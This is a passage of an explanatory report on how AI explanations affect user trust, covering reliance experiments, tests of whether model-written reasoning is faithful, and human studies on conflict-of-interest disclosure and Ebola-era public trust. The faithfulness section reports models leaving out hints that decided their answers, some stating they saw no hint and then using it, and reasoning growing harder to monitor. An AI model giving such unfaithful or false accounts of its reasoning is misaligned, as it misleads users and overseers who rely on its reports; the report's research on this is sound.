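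Adding an explanation to the sources increased agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong answers by 8.7. At those rates, adding explanations raises scores only if the system is right more than about 57% of the time, which is close to the break-even point in the mole experiment. Theta was right less often than that, so people did slightly better with sources alone. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have scored 74% with explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone. Developers could reasonably choose different designs depending on whether they want users to notice errors or to get the most answers right.

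Contradictions in an explanation can also help people notice that an answer is wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. For example, one explanation included the claim that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's people, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share about half. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it did not, and about 73% when there was no explanation.

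So the contradictions roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation, and seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own figures showed to be wrong. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so it is also unclear whether a contradiction would have led people to reject a right answer.

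### Evidence in place of explanations

People are more likely to check evidence when it is on the same screen. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The documents behind each verdict were one click away, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The researchers compared ordinary explanations of the verdict, explanations of why the AI was uncertain, and only a restatement of the verdict and its confidence.

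| | Ordinary explanation | Explanation of uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Gap | 36.6 points | 39.3 points | 37.3 points |

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. People told right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well in all three groups, and explanations neither helped nor misled them much. One reason may be that people without explanations read more. 83% of them opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. The explanations also quoted the documents, so a reader could see which passage to check.

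Every participant had the documents, so we can't tell from the experiment whether evidence protects people from persuasive explanations, though Warren and colleagues lean toward that conclusion. Participants may also have been more willing to reject the AI's verdicts because choosing to "do more research" is easier than declaring the AI wrong. Evidence can also persuade people for poor reasons. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was credible. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the source of the trust correlation cited earlier, reprints this experiment, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

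### Partial explanations and counter-arguments

Designers could try to keep people from accepting explanations too readily by leaving them part of the reasoning to do. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Some saw a full explanation of the AI's suggestion, some a partial one and some none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

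This fits the argument about the effort of checking. Anyone can add up the lengths along a path or recognize a spelling mistake once it is pointed out, so a full explanation makes errors easy to find. Withholding part of it only makes checking harder. A partial explanation might do better where full ones mislead, as they did with moles, but these experiments didn't include such a task.

Another approach is to argue against the AI's answer when the user seems too trusting. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had laypeople answer science questions and doctors diagnose patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems, answering each one before and after seeing the AI's answer. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

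Doctors' trust ratings predicted whether they would accept the AI's next diagnosis. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers then had the system adjust its explanations to the ratings. If trust was above 8, it added a reason its answer might be wrong, such as a message that gave bronchitis as the diagnosis but noted that another condition was possible. If trust was below 5, it gave reasons for its answer.

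When users' trust was high, the counter-arguments reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%, depending on the task. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%. Both worked less well when the system showed them on every problem. With an AI that overstated its confidence, showing counter-arguments on every problem left highly trusting users worse off than showing none.

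These results count against the view that explanations only push people toward the AI's answer, but they don't show that people weighed the reasons. GPT-4o wrote a counter-argument for every possible answer, right or wrong, so users couldn't tell from seeing one whether a particular answer was wrong. The counter-arguments may simply have made people stop and think. In a related test with the science questions, a compulsory ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced overreliance, even though it came with no reasons.

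Each group had only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors, and the method depends on knowing how much the user trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason could not accurately estimate this from people's behavior, so a chatbot would have to keep asking users how much they trust it. In most ordinary use, people would also lack the quick feedback that participants had, so their trust might depend less on how well the AI was performing.

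### Small gains on average

Most explanations in everyday products come without forced pauses or counter-arguments. The same was true in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, where people followed more of the right advice but rejected no more of the wrong advice. The simplest display in the experiment showed one verdict, and the fullest added separate verdicts for the photos and the specifications, with an explanation for each. With the fullest display, people followed more of the right advice (77.4%, compared with 67.8% for the simplest) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4%, compared with 43.8%).

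For each point they gained on right advice, participants therefore lost 0.88 points on wrong advice. If their agreement had risen equally on right and wrong advice, they would have lost exactly one point for each point gained, so the richer display did little beyond making them agree more. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because the AI was right three times in four, but participants would have reached 75% by always accepting its advice. When they overruled the AI, they were more than twice as likely to reject right advice as to correct a mistake.

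In Marusich and colleagues' experiment on predicting people's grades and incomes, participants were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw the prediction alone.

An explanation may also help and mislead the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help and showed some of them which features had influenced each recommendation. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible for the decision, and both attitudes were associated with following more wrong advice. After the researchers accounted for these two attitudes, people who found the AI more transparent were less likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice. The researchers varied only whether people saw explanations,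 so the links between attitudes and behavior are correlations. If those links are causal, explanations could have two sizable effects that offset each other, leaving an average effect near zero.

The newest meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), finds a small average effect. It combined experiments with 4,589 participants in total. People given AI advice and explanations performed better than people with no help, but explanations added little to the benefit of advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. An earlier meta-analysis, which Mishra and colleagues cite, found no added benefit from explanations.

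The type of explanation made no significant difference in Haag's analysis, while in the maze experiments a highlighted path reduced overreliance and written directions did not. These results may seem inconsistent because sorting explanations by type groups a heat map that exposes an obvious mistake with one that only an expert could interpret. Haag also measured task performance, which can rise even if people don't get better at judging the advice. A better test would sort the experiments by how easily participants could check the explanation, and would report separately how often they followed right and wrong advice.

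## Whether the explanation truly reports how the answer was reached

The laypeople in the mole experiment read explanations that GPT-4V had written for another model's answers. These explanations supported the answers, right or wrong, and could not show how the other model had reached them. The same problem can arise when a language model explains its own answer. It writes text that suits the request for reasons, and that text may or may not match the computation behind the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on the explanations that models write about themselves, considers them unlikely to come from genuine introspection.

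### Plausible, correct and faithful

Suppose the woman tells the chatbot that her husband thinks the mole is nothing. The chatbot would have told her to see a doctor based on the photograph alone, but the remark shifts its answer toward "probably harmless". It could then give any of these reasons.

| Reason | Plausible | Correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The edge is even." | Yes | Yes | No |
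| "Moles on the forearm never become melanomas." | To some people | No | No |
| "Your husband thinks it's nothing." | No | No | Yes |

A plausible reason convinces the reader. A correct reason states true facts that support the answer. The husband's opinion doesn't qualify, because he knows no more about moles than she does. A faithful reason reports what led to the answer. The faithful reason in the table is the least convincing, but it would have helped her most, because it would have shown her that the chatbot had only repeated her husband's opinion.

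As in the earlier lighting example, she can check the edge without learning whether it affected the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points to a similar gap in previous research, which found models' explanations convincing but did not establish that they described how the models behave.

### Adding a hint

Researchers can't observe a model's reasons directly, so they change the input and see whether the answer changes. In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient but not in another whose record differs only in age. Age must have affected the diagnosis, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

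In a common version of the test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers where the reasoning mentions it.

Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an early study from 2023, in which Miles Turpin and co-authors gave models prompts with built-in biases, such as worked examples in which the position of the answers followed a pattern, or an answer attributed to an authority. The biases changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations never mentioned them.

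Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, can also leave out what influenced their answers. For the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers tested two such models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hints also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned them, so users could not take length as a sign of candor.

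Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, some of them from early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the hinted runs. In those cases, the least faithful model mentioned the hint 39.7% of the time and the most faithful 89.9%. How a model was trained predicted how often it mentioned the hint better than its size did. When the hint invited the model to agree with someone's opinion, the kind most like the husband's remark, the models mentioned it 53.9% of the time.

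These rates depend heavily on who or what counts them. In related work, Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. For the opinion hints, agreement between methods was at one point hardly better than chance, so the 53.9% is rough. Rates can also vary widely within one model. Young describes Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but under 2% of helpful ones.

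Critics of the test point out that leaving something out differs from misreporting it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A doctor might look again at a scan because a colleague seemed doubtful, find a real fracture, and report only the fracture. Her report would be incomplete, but few people would call it false. The objection is weaker when the hint alone determined the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models wrote that they saw no hint in a question and then gave the hinted answer.

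Another problem is that some switches may be due to chance rather than the hint. As *From Plausible to Actionable* notes, a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Young reduced this problem by setting the models to vary as little as possible. Mayne and colleagues add that hints mislead better models less often, which leaves researchers fewer cases to examine. They quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness."

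Other researchers cut the written reasoning short or insert a mistake into it, leaving the question unchanged, and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably did not need those steps. Young reports that in Anthropic's early tests of this kind, the importance of the written steps varied widely between tasks. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether each step is necessary and sufficient for the answer. It cites a finding that training models only to get answers right lowered their faithfulness by 10 to 14 points and left their accuracy unchanged. High accuracy therefore does not show that a model's explanations are faithful.

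### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues test explanations without using hints. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. From seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, they took 7,000 pairs of similar cases, which usually differed in one or two facts. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They gave five other language models a tested model's answer to one case and had them predict its answer to the other, with and without the tested model's explanation.

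If *A* is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *B* their accuracy with it, the score is

(*B* − *A*) / (1 − *A*)

The score is the share of the remaining errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, the score would be 9/30, or 30%. The real explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for scores between 11.0% and 36.5%. No explanation could have scored 100%, because the models' answers vary by chance. For Qwen3-32B, whose explanations scored 35.6%, the researchers estimated that a perfect predictor would have scored 77.8%.

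So the explanations carried information about later behavior, though less than half of what was available in that case. They helped most with diabetes (42.8%) and least with moral dilemmas (6.0%). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could do nothing and let a car kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to do nothing, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, though anyone who believed its explanation would have expected it to do nothing again.

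Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it led all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 15.1% for the smallest model tested. Changes in sex or race seldom caused these failures. On the income task, the explanations failed more often when the cases differed in education or occupation, and the researchers think the models had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts.

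An explanation could also help with prediction just by being sensible. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models' own explanations scored 35.9% and the substitutes 31.7%. The other four families showed smaller differences in the same direction. They take this as evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide, which is more hopeful than the position paper's view. But the substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, even though they could not have reported the tested model's reasoning. Most of the predictive value seems to come from criteria that many models share.

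The predictors were also language models, and people might learn more or less from the same text. Each task had only two possible answers, which makes prediction easier than it would be for a long conversation.

Explanations from the newest models may be harder to assess. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say the reasoning of their recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. They also report that no leading developer publishes all five of the measures they recommend, which include faithfulness.

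### The reasoning that users see

Many people who read an AI system's "thinking" are reading a summary of it. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, the company's interface never returns the full reasoning of its Claude models. A different model writes a summary, and on the newest models developers receive the summary only if they request it. OpenAI also withholds the full reasoning and offers a summary on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes its "thought summaries" as condensed versions of the model's raw thoughts.

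A summary of an AI system's reasoning may not match the full reasoning, which itself may not match the computation that produced the answer. According to Anthropic's guide, summaries keep the key ideas, but a summary might still omit a hint such as "her husband isn't worried" because it looks like a minor detail, even if it decided the answer.

In Young's keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress any mention of it in the answer. Answers may also omit the hint because they are shorter. Either way, a user who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

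Condensed reasoning still influences people. In the hiring experiment, Chen and colleagues had a model streamline Gemini's full reasoning to imitate what commercial chatbots show. The streamlined text, which appeared word by word as if the AI were thinking at that moment, increased agreement with the AI.

### Which kinds of trust need faithfulness

Fok and Weld argued that an unfaithful explanation of a single answer can be good enough if the user can check it. A clear path through a maze proves that the exit is right, even if whoever drew it had guessed. Afroogh and colleagues draw a related distinction between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works, and a user who wants to know whether an answer is true mainly needs the second. An explanation she has checked gives her good grounds for believing the answer but little evidence about whether to trust the system, because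 the path through the maze would be just as valid if a terrible model had drawn it.

This works less well when the reasons don't settle the question. An even edge is only one of several signs, so the woman depends on the chatbot to mention anything that points the other way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are five signs, and each looks normal in 80% of harmless moles and 30% of melanomas, independently of the others. If the chatbot always describes the edge, a normal edge multiplies the odds that the mole is harmless by 80/30, or about 2.7.

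Now suppose the chatbot has already settled on "harmless" and then mentions a randomly chosen sign that looks normal. It will find one in almost every harmless mole, but also in 83% of melanomas, so checking the sign it mentions multiplies the odds that the mole is harmless by only 1.2. Although the explanation is true and she has checked it, she has learned almost nothing. She could protect herself by checking all five signs, if she knew what they were. The value of this kind of evidence depends heavily on whether the chatbot chose its reasons before or after its answer.

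Faithfulness matters more directly when people use an explanation to predict what a system will do. The man whose credit file includes a stranger's debts needs to know what would change the model's decision. If the lender's explanation cites the debts but the model actually rejected him because of his address, he could spend months correcting the file and be no closer to a loan. The explanation would fail him even though he can confirm that the debts are in the file.

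An unfaithful explanation can still support a prediction, since explanations borrowed from other models did almost as well as the models' own. Borrowed explanations work when a model uses the same criteria as most others and fail when it uses different ones, as GPT-5.2 did with the men and women in the road. A user can't tell from the text whether the model uses the usual criteria. The borrowed explanations also show that a high score on the prediction test can mean either that an explanation is faithful or just that the model behaves as a sensible reader would expect.

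Trust based on results doesn't require faithful explanations, but such explanations could help show whether old test results still apply. If one showed that the lighting had affected the answer, staff at a hospital with different lamps would know to run the tests again.

The woman can also try a rough version of the hint test. She can ask about the same photograph in two new conversations, mentioning her husband's worry in only one. She should repeat both versions several times, because the answers may vary by chance. If the answers consistently shift toward her husband's opinion when she mentions it, she has learned that it affects them, even if every explanation is about the edge.

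## How people can follow advice they distrust, and refuse advice they understand

Even if the woman discovers that the chatbot has been repeating her husband's opinion, she may still skip the doctor. In experiments, people have followed advisers they had just learned to distrust. During two Ebola epidemics, people who distrusted the authorities were less likely to follow health advice, and in one epidemic they understood the disease as well as anyone else. All of these advisers were human, so applying the results to AI needs justification.

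### Choosing the worse lottery

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, studied what happens when advisers admit that they gain from their advice. For the first of six experiments, they recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh, half as advisers and half as choosers. Each chooser picked one of two lotteries, A or B, and then rolled a die for a prize. The best prize was a $20 Amazon voucher in A and a $5 voucher in B. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred A.

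The adviser wrote a recommendation and a reason for it on a form, then handed the form to the chooser, a stranger. The form listed every prize, so the chooser knew as much as the adviser did. The chooser then marked a choice on the form while the adviser watched.

Twenty-seven of the advisers got a roll of the die whether the chooser took A or B. Of these, 93% recommended A, and 93% of their choosers took it. The other 93 advisers got a roll only if the chooser took B. The researchers told 52 of them not to mention this and had the remaining 41 write it on the form, including the words "I get nothing if you choose die A."

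| | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser recommended the worse lottery | 77% | 88% |
| Chooser took the worse lottery | 42% | 76% |
| *When the adviser recommended the worse lottery:* | | |
| Chooser took it | 53% | 81% |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.35 | 2.86 |
| Wish to help the adviser, out of 5 | 3.03 | 3.44 |
| Discomfort at refusing, out of 5 | 2.57 | 3.14 |

The difference in advisers' recommendations could be due to chance, but the difference in choosers' actions is too large for that. The trust score measures how strongly choosers agreed that the adviser had put the choosers' interests first. It fell significantly in the 76 pairs where the adviser recommended B (*P* = 0.02). Across all 93 pairs, the fall was smaller and not quite significant (*P* = 0.07), but trust also fell in three later experiments that compared disclosure with silence.

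Choosers who read the disclosure learned that the adviser had a reason to mislead them and trusted the adviser less, but they followed the advice more often. Choosers as a group still rated lottery A's prizes as more attractive, and those who had read a disclosure were less pleased with what they had picked, so they had not come to like lottery B.

When the researchers raised the top prize to $50, in an experiment with 62 pairs, disclosure increased the share taking the worse lottery from 30% to 75%. So the effect wasn't limited to small prizes like a $20 voucher, where giving up a chance of winning may be a fair trade for avoiding an awkward moment. In another experiment, where only the adviser knew what the "mystery gift" in each lottery was, disclosure increased the share from 55% to 82%.

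### Disclosure heard as a request

Sah and colleagues think choosers took the disclosure as a request. Choosers learned from it that the adviser was biased, but also that the adviser would lose a prize if they refused the advice, and both people knew this. The researchers call this the panhandler effect, because people who would cross the street to avoid a beggar often give when the beggar asks them directly.

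The pressure choosers reported could account statistically for much of the effect of disclosure. But they rated it after choosing, and someone who has just taken the worse lottery may say she wanted to help to explain her choice. Better evidence comes from the experiments that changed the situation. The table shows the share of choosers who took the worse lottery after a disclosure, with and without each of four changes.

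| | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| A third party disclosed the conflict, not the adviser | 75% | 53% |
| The adviser didn't know that the chooser knew | 60% | 43% |
| The chooser could revise the choice after the adviser left | 71% | 41% |
| The chooser decided alone from the start | 71% | 42% |

Trust was about the same whether the warning came from the adviser or from the printed instructions. The information was also the same, so the extra 22 points probably came from having the adviser say it.

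Letting people revise their choice is close to Kelman's test for compliance, which is whether people stop conforming when nobody is watching. Many who had followed the advice changed their minds once the adviser had gone, but nobody did if their adviser had not disclosed the conflict of interest.

The effect remained when people decided in private. Of these people, 12% chose the worse lottery when the adviser had disclosed nothing, and 42% did when the adviser had disclosed the conflict. They had met the adviser a few minutes earlier and knew their choice determined whether that person would be emailed a $5 voucher, so some may have chosen the worse lottery out of kindness.

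It is also unclear whether a third-party warning protects people or merely does no harm, because the experiment on these warnings had no group with a hidden conflict. When the adviser recommended B, 52% of choosers with a third-party warning took it, compared with 53% of those without a warning in the first experiment, where the prizes were slightly different.

People may also follow advice because they feel uncomfortable rejecting it when doing so would suggest that the adviser is biased, a reluctance that *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) calls "insinuation anxiety". On a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut, a man paid more than 250 passengers to fill in a survey, offering each either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he made no recommendation, 8% took the lottery. When he recommended it, 20% did. When he added that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did,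 even though they trusted him less after hearing about the bonus.

Sah also reports a trial at the Cleveland Clinic that used several of the remedies. The hospital, not the doctor, mailed patients a letter before their appointment if their doctor had financial ties to industry worth $20,000 or more. About 1,900 patients took part, including a control group whose letters didn't mention the payments. Although 57% of patients knew about their doctor's ties, the disclosure had no significant effect on their trust in the doctor or on how many appointments they missed. Only 6% of those who remembered the letter said it had affected their opinion of the doctor. Without the social pressure, disclosure seems to have done very little. Sah suggests that patients avoided the obvious conclusion because finding another doctor while ill is hard.

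### Disclosure taken as a sign of expertise

Disclosing a bias can also make people trust an adviser more. Sah describes recordings of more than 250 consultations in which surgeons at four US veterans' hospitals told men that they had early prostate cancer. Surgery and radiation were both reasonable options. Some surgeons admitted that their specialty biased them toward surgery. Six months later, 71% of their patients had chosen surgery, compared with 26% of the other surgeons' patients.

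Most of that gap may have other causes, since surgeons might make the admission more often to men whose cancer suits an operation. In a randomized version, about 450 men watched an actor playing the surgeon, and hearing the admission raised the share choosing surgery from 65% to 74%. The men who heard it rated the surgeon's expertise higher, and this seemed to explain their choice, rather than any pressure to comply.

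Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found the same effect in written advice. People trusted a blogger more, and thought better of the recommendation and the sponsor, when the post carried a notice that a company had sponsored it. Apparently they took sponsorship as a sign that the blogger knew the subject. According to Sah's review, fewer than half of those who saw the notice could recall it. When the researchers asked readers to write down their thoughts about the notice, the post became less persuasive, but it was often still at least as persuasive as a post without a notice.

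This only appears to conflict with the lottery results. In the lottery experiments, the disclosure was nearly the only new thing the chooser learned from the adviser, whereas in the blog it was one line among many, and readers took it in without thinking about what it meant.

### What could carry over to a machine

A plain written disclosure from a chatbot probably creates little pressure of this kind, because the pressure depends on having someone to disappoint. The mole chatbot gets no bonus, and the woman can close the app, think it over for a week and change her mind without facing anybody. The panhandler effect was weakest in roughly these conditions. The company behind the chatbot may well profit from its advice, but she has never met anyone who works there.

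That could change if the product has a name and a warm voice and often sounds hurt, since some of the effect survived even when choosers were alone. The pressure would return in full if a person delivered the AI's advice. A doctor who tells a patient in person that the hospital's software recommends a scan, and that the hospital earns a fee for each one, is a human adviser with a visible stake.

The expertise cue is more likely to carry over, because it worked on people reading text by themselves. Suppose the chatbot's answer ends with a line saying that skin clinics pay the company for each booking. The woman might conclude that dermatologists think well of the chatbot, when she has learned only that the company earns money by sending her to them. Chatbot answers are often long, and people skim them, as the blog readers seem to have done with the sponsorship notice. But sponsorship may improve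 a blogger's image without improving a chatbot's, and some users would just see an advertisement.

An experiment could tell these possibilities apart by adding the disclosure to some answers and measuring trust and behavior. If users take the disclosure as a request, trust should fall while more of them follow the advice. If they take it as a sign of expertise, trust and compliance should both rise. If it works as a warning, which is the purpose of disclosure rules, both should fall.

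People do follow AI advice they distrust. Many of the students who had watched GPT-4.5 fail four times still switched to its answer when they were unsure of their own. The AI had nothing to gain from persuading them, so they weren't necessarily being polite. They may have felt that their own guess was no better.

### Distrust without ignorance in Monrovia

The opposite failure is to reject good advice despite understanding it. The Ebola epidemic of 2014–15 killed more than 11,000 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Liberia's government imposed a curfew, banned gatherings, and told people not to care for sick relatives at home or wash their dead before burial. Officials could explain these measures, but most people had no way to test the explanation, and their long experience of official corruption gave them reason to doubt it.

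Blair, Morse and Tsai (2017), in *Public health and public trust*, surveyed 1,572 adults in their homes in Monrovia, Liberia's capital, between December 2014 and January 2015. Of the people approached, 95% took part. Only 24% of respondents trusted the government and 27% the health ministry. The researchers scored each person's trust from 0 to 6 and estimated how people at the two ends of the scale differed, after adjusting for neighborhood, income, education and other characteristics.

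| | Least trust | Most trust |
|---|---|---|
| Kept chlorinated water at home | 74% | 85% |
| Avoided physical contact | 80% | 89% |
| Obeyed the curfew | 87% | 95% |
| Obeyed the ban on gatherings | 74% | 91% |
| Supported the curfew | 61% | 91% |
| Supported burial by government health workers | 49% | 63% |

People who distrusted the government knew as much about Ebola as people who trusted it. They were no more likely to think that it spreads through the air or that drinking salt water cures it, and they could name slightly more of the ways it spreads. The most trusting people were more likely to believe, wrongly, that Ebola can spread before symptoms appear (67% against 57%). Blair and colleagues conclude that information alone may not change behavior if people don't trust its source.

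The conclusion is plausible, but the survey supports it less firmly than it might appear from the table. Most people took precautions whatever they thought of the government. People whose trust was one standard deviation higher scored only 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations higher on precautions, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in precautions. Knowledge and caution are also hard to separate here, because someone who thinks healthy-looking people can pass on Ebola has an extra reason to keep her distance.

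Respondents reported their own behavior, and people who trust a government may be more willing to say they obeyed it. The survey took place once, about four months after the epidemic's peak, and interviewers avoided households with known or suspected cases. Hardship could also explain part of the link, since a woman who has lost her job may blame the government and be less able to buy hand sanitizer. Blair and colleagues found less trust among people who had suffered more in the epidemic. Arthur, Horng and colleagues (2022), in *Community trust of government and non-governmental organizations during the 2014-16 Ebola epidemic*, asked 1,433 Liberians in 2018 to recall how their trust had changed. In the town with the most cases, trust had fallen between the start of the epidemic and its peak. Distrust may therefore be a result of the epidemic as well as a cause of its spread.

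Knowing how a disease spreads is also only one kind of understanding. *Are socio-demographic and economic characteristics good predictors of misinformation during an epidemic?* (Maffioli and Gonzalez, 2022) draws on a phone survey that asked 2,265 Liberians, after the epidemic, who had brought Ebola to the country. People were about 14 percentage points more likely to give a false answer for each standard deviation of distrust. This is partly circular, since blaming the government counted as a false answer and is itself a form of distrust. Still, some people who could list the symptoms correctly may have believed rumors about where the disease came from.

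### North Kivu

Vinck, Pham and colleagues (2019) found similar correlations during a later outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For *Institutional trust and misinformation in the response to the 2018–19 Ebola outbreak*, they surveyed 961 adults in two cities in North Kivu, a province with a long-running armed conflict. Only 31.9% trusted local authorities to represent their interests, and a quarter believed the outbreak was not real. People with low trust were less likely to say they would accept an Ebola vaccine or seek care at a clinic or hospital.

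Most respondents had received plenty of information. They averaged 4.7 on a six-point information score, according to The Communication Initiative's summary of the survey, *Institutional Trust and Misinformation in the Response to the 2018-19 Ebola Outbreak*. About 91% thought that vaccines in general work, but only 66% thought that Ebola vaccines do. Those who would refuse an Ebola vaccine most often said it was unsafe. They had heard the advice and disagreed with it, which is different from understanding and accepting its reasoning but refusing anyway. Distrust may be why official assurances about safety didn't convince them, but the survey can't show that.

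The percentages depend on whom researchers ask and how. *Knowledge and beliefs about Ebola virus in a conflict-affected area*, which covered the province more widely, found that 83% of respondents trusted health workers and 85% would take the vaccine, compared with 61.5% and 63.3% in the two cities.

If distrust does cause refusal, a clearer explanation from an AI system would not help every user who rejects its advice. Suppose the woman's health insurer supplies the mole chatbot. She reads that the mole's edge is even, checks her arm, and agrees. But she also knows that the insurer saves money whenever someone doesn't see a doctor, so she wonders what the chatbot left out and sees one anyway. If the mole is harmless, a researcher would record her visit as underreliance, even though her suspicion is reasonable. More detail about the mole's edge wouldn't address that suspicion, but evidence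 about how the insurer tested the chatbot might.

An endorsement from a more widely trusted organization might not persuade people to follow advice. In Monrovia, 73% of people trusted international aid organizations, which were urging many of the same precautions as the government. But people who trusted these organizations more were no more likely to take the precautions.

### What the canvassers changed

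Liberia's government eventually found a way to persuade people. *Building Credibility and Cooperation in Low-Trust Settings* (Tsai, Morse and Blair, 2020) describes how the health ministry first sent its own staff door to door, where they met disbelief and sometimes violence. The government then recruited volunteers from the communities, trained them for a day or two, and gave them official T-shirts, vests or badges.

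Tsai and colleagues measured the effect using the same Monrovia survey, so their results are not independent of the finding that linked trust to precautions. About 40% of respondents said government health workers had visited them to talk about Ebola. These respondents were 9 percentage points more likely to trust the health ministry than similar people in the same community who reported no visit, and their support for the disputed control policies was 15 points higher. They were also 10 points less likely to have attended a banned gathering, but no less likely to have broken the curfew.

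The volunteers meant to visit every household but missed some. The visits weren't randomly assigned, but Tsai and colleagues argue that which households were missed was close to chance. They questioned 610 of the respondents again in March 2015 and found some support for this, because those who had been more trusting in December were no more likely to have had a visit since. Trust in the ministry rose by about 10 points more among people visited that winter than among the rest, although this estimate is less certain.

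People who reported a visit could also name more symptoms of the disease and more ways of catching it, but there is evidence against this knowledge explaining the change in behavior. Outreach by aid organizations was also associated with greater knowledge, yet it had no strong link with obeying the rules or with attitudes to the government.

The survey cannot show that local canvassers did better than officials would have, because it compares people who had a visit with people who didn't. The evidence that official staff failed comes from interviews and reports at the time. The canvassers also had the advantage of coming later, when more people had seen Ebola kill. Some canvassers said that the deaths of health workers helped convince their neighbors that the government was not behind the disease.

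Tsai and colleagues argue that the volunteers became credible because their neighbors could watch them and punish them. Familiarity alone does not seem to explain why people listened, since only 30% of those who reported visits had known the canvassers beforehand, and some residents threw stones at them. Many residents suspected that anyone in a ministry T-shirt was getting rich from Ebola. One canvasser, accused of helping the government choose people to kill, asked why he would still be wearing slippers if he had been paid. Other canvassers gave out their phone numbers or showed residents where they lived, so that people could find them if the advice turned out to be false, which a liar would have had good reason to avoid.

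This account rests on about 80 interviews, most of them done after the worst was over and largely with people who had taken part in the outreach. The researchers also deliberately sampled more communities where outreach had been intense. The interviews therefore show what the persuaders thought had worked. Residents may have followed the advice for other reasons, such as hearing the same message every week or seeing neighbors risk their lives for no pay. In Sierra Leone, religious leaders interviewed for *Building confidence in crises* said they won people's confidence partly by presenting themselves as trusted figures outside politics. Measuring how much the threat of punishment mattered would require an experiment in which only some canvassers gave out their addresses.

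The gain in trust may not have lasted. *The lasting influence of Ebola* found that distrust of the government was still common in all three Liberian communities where discussions were held three years after the epidemic.

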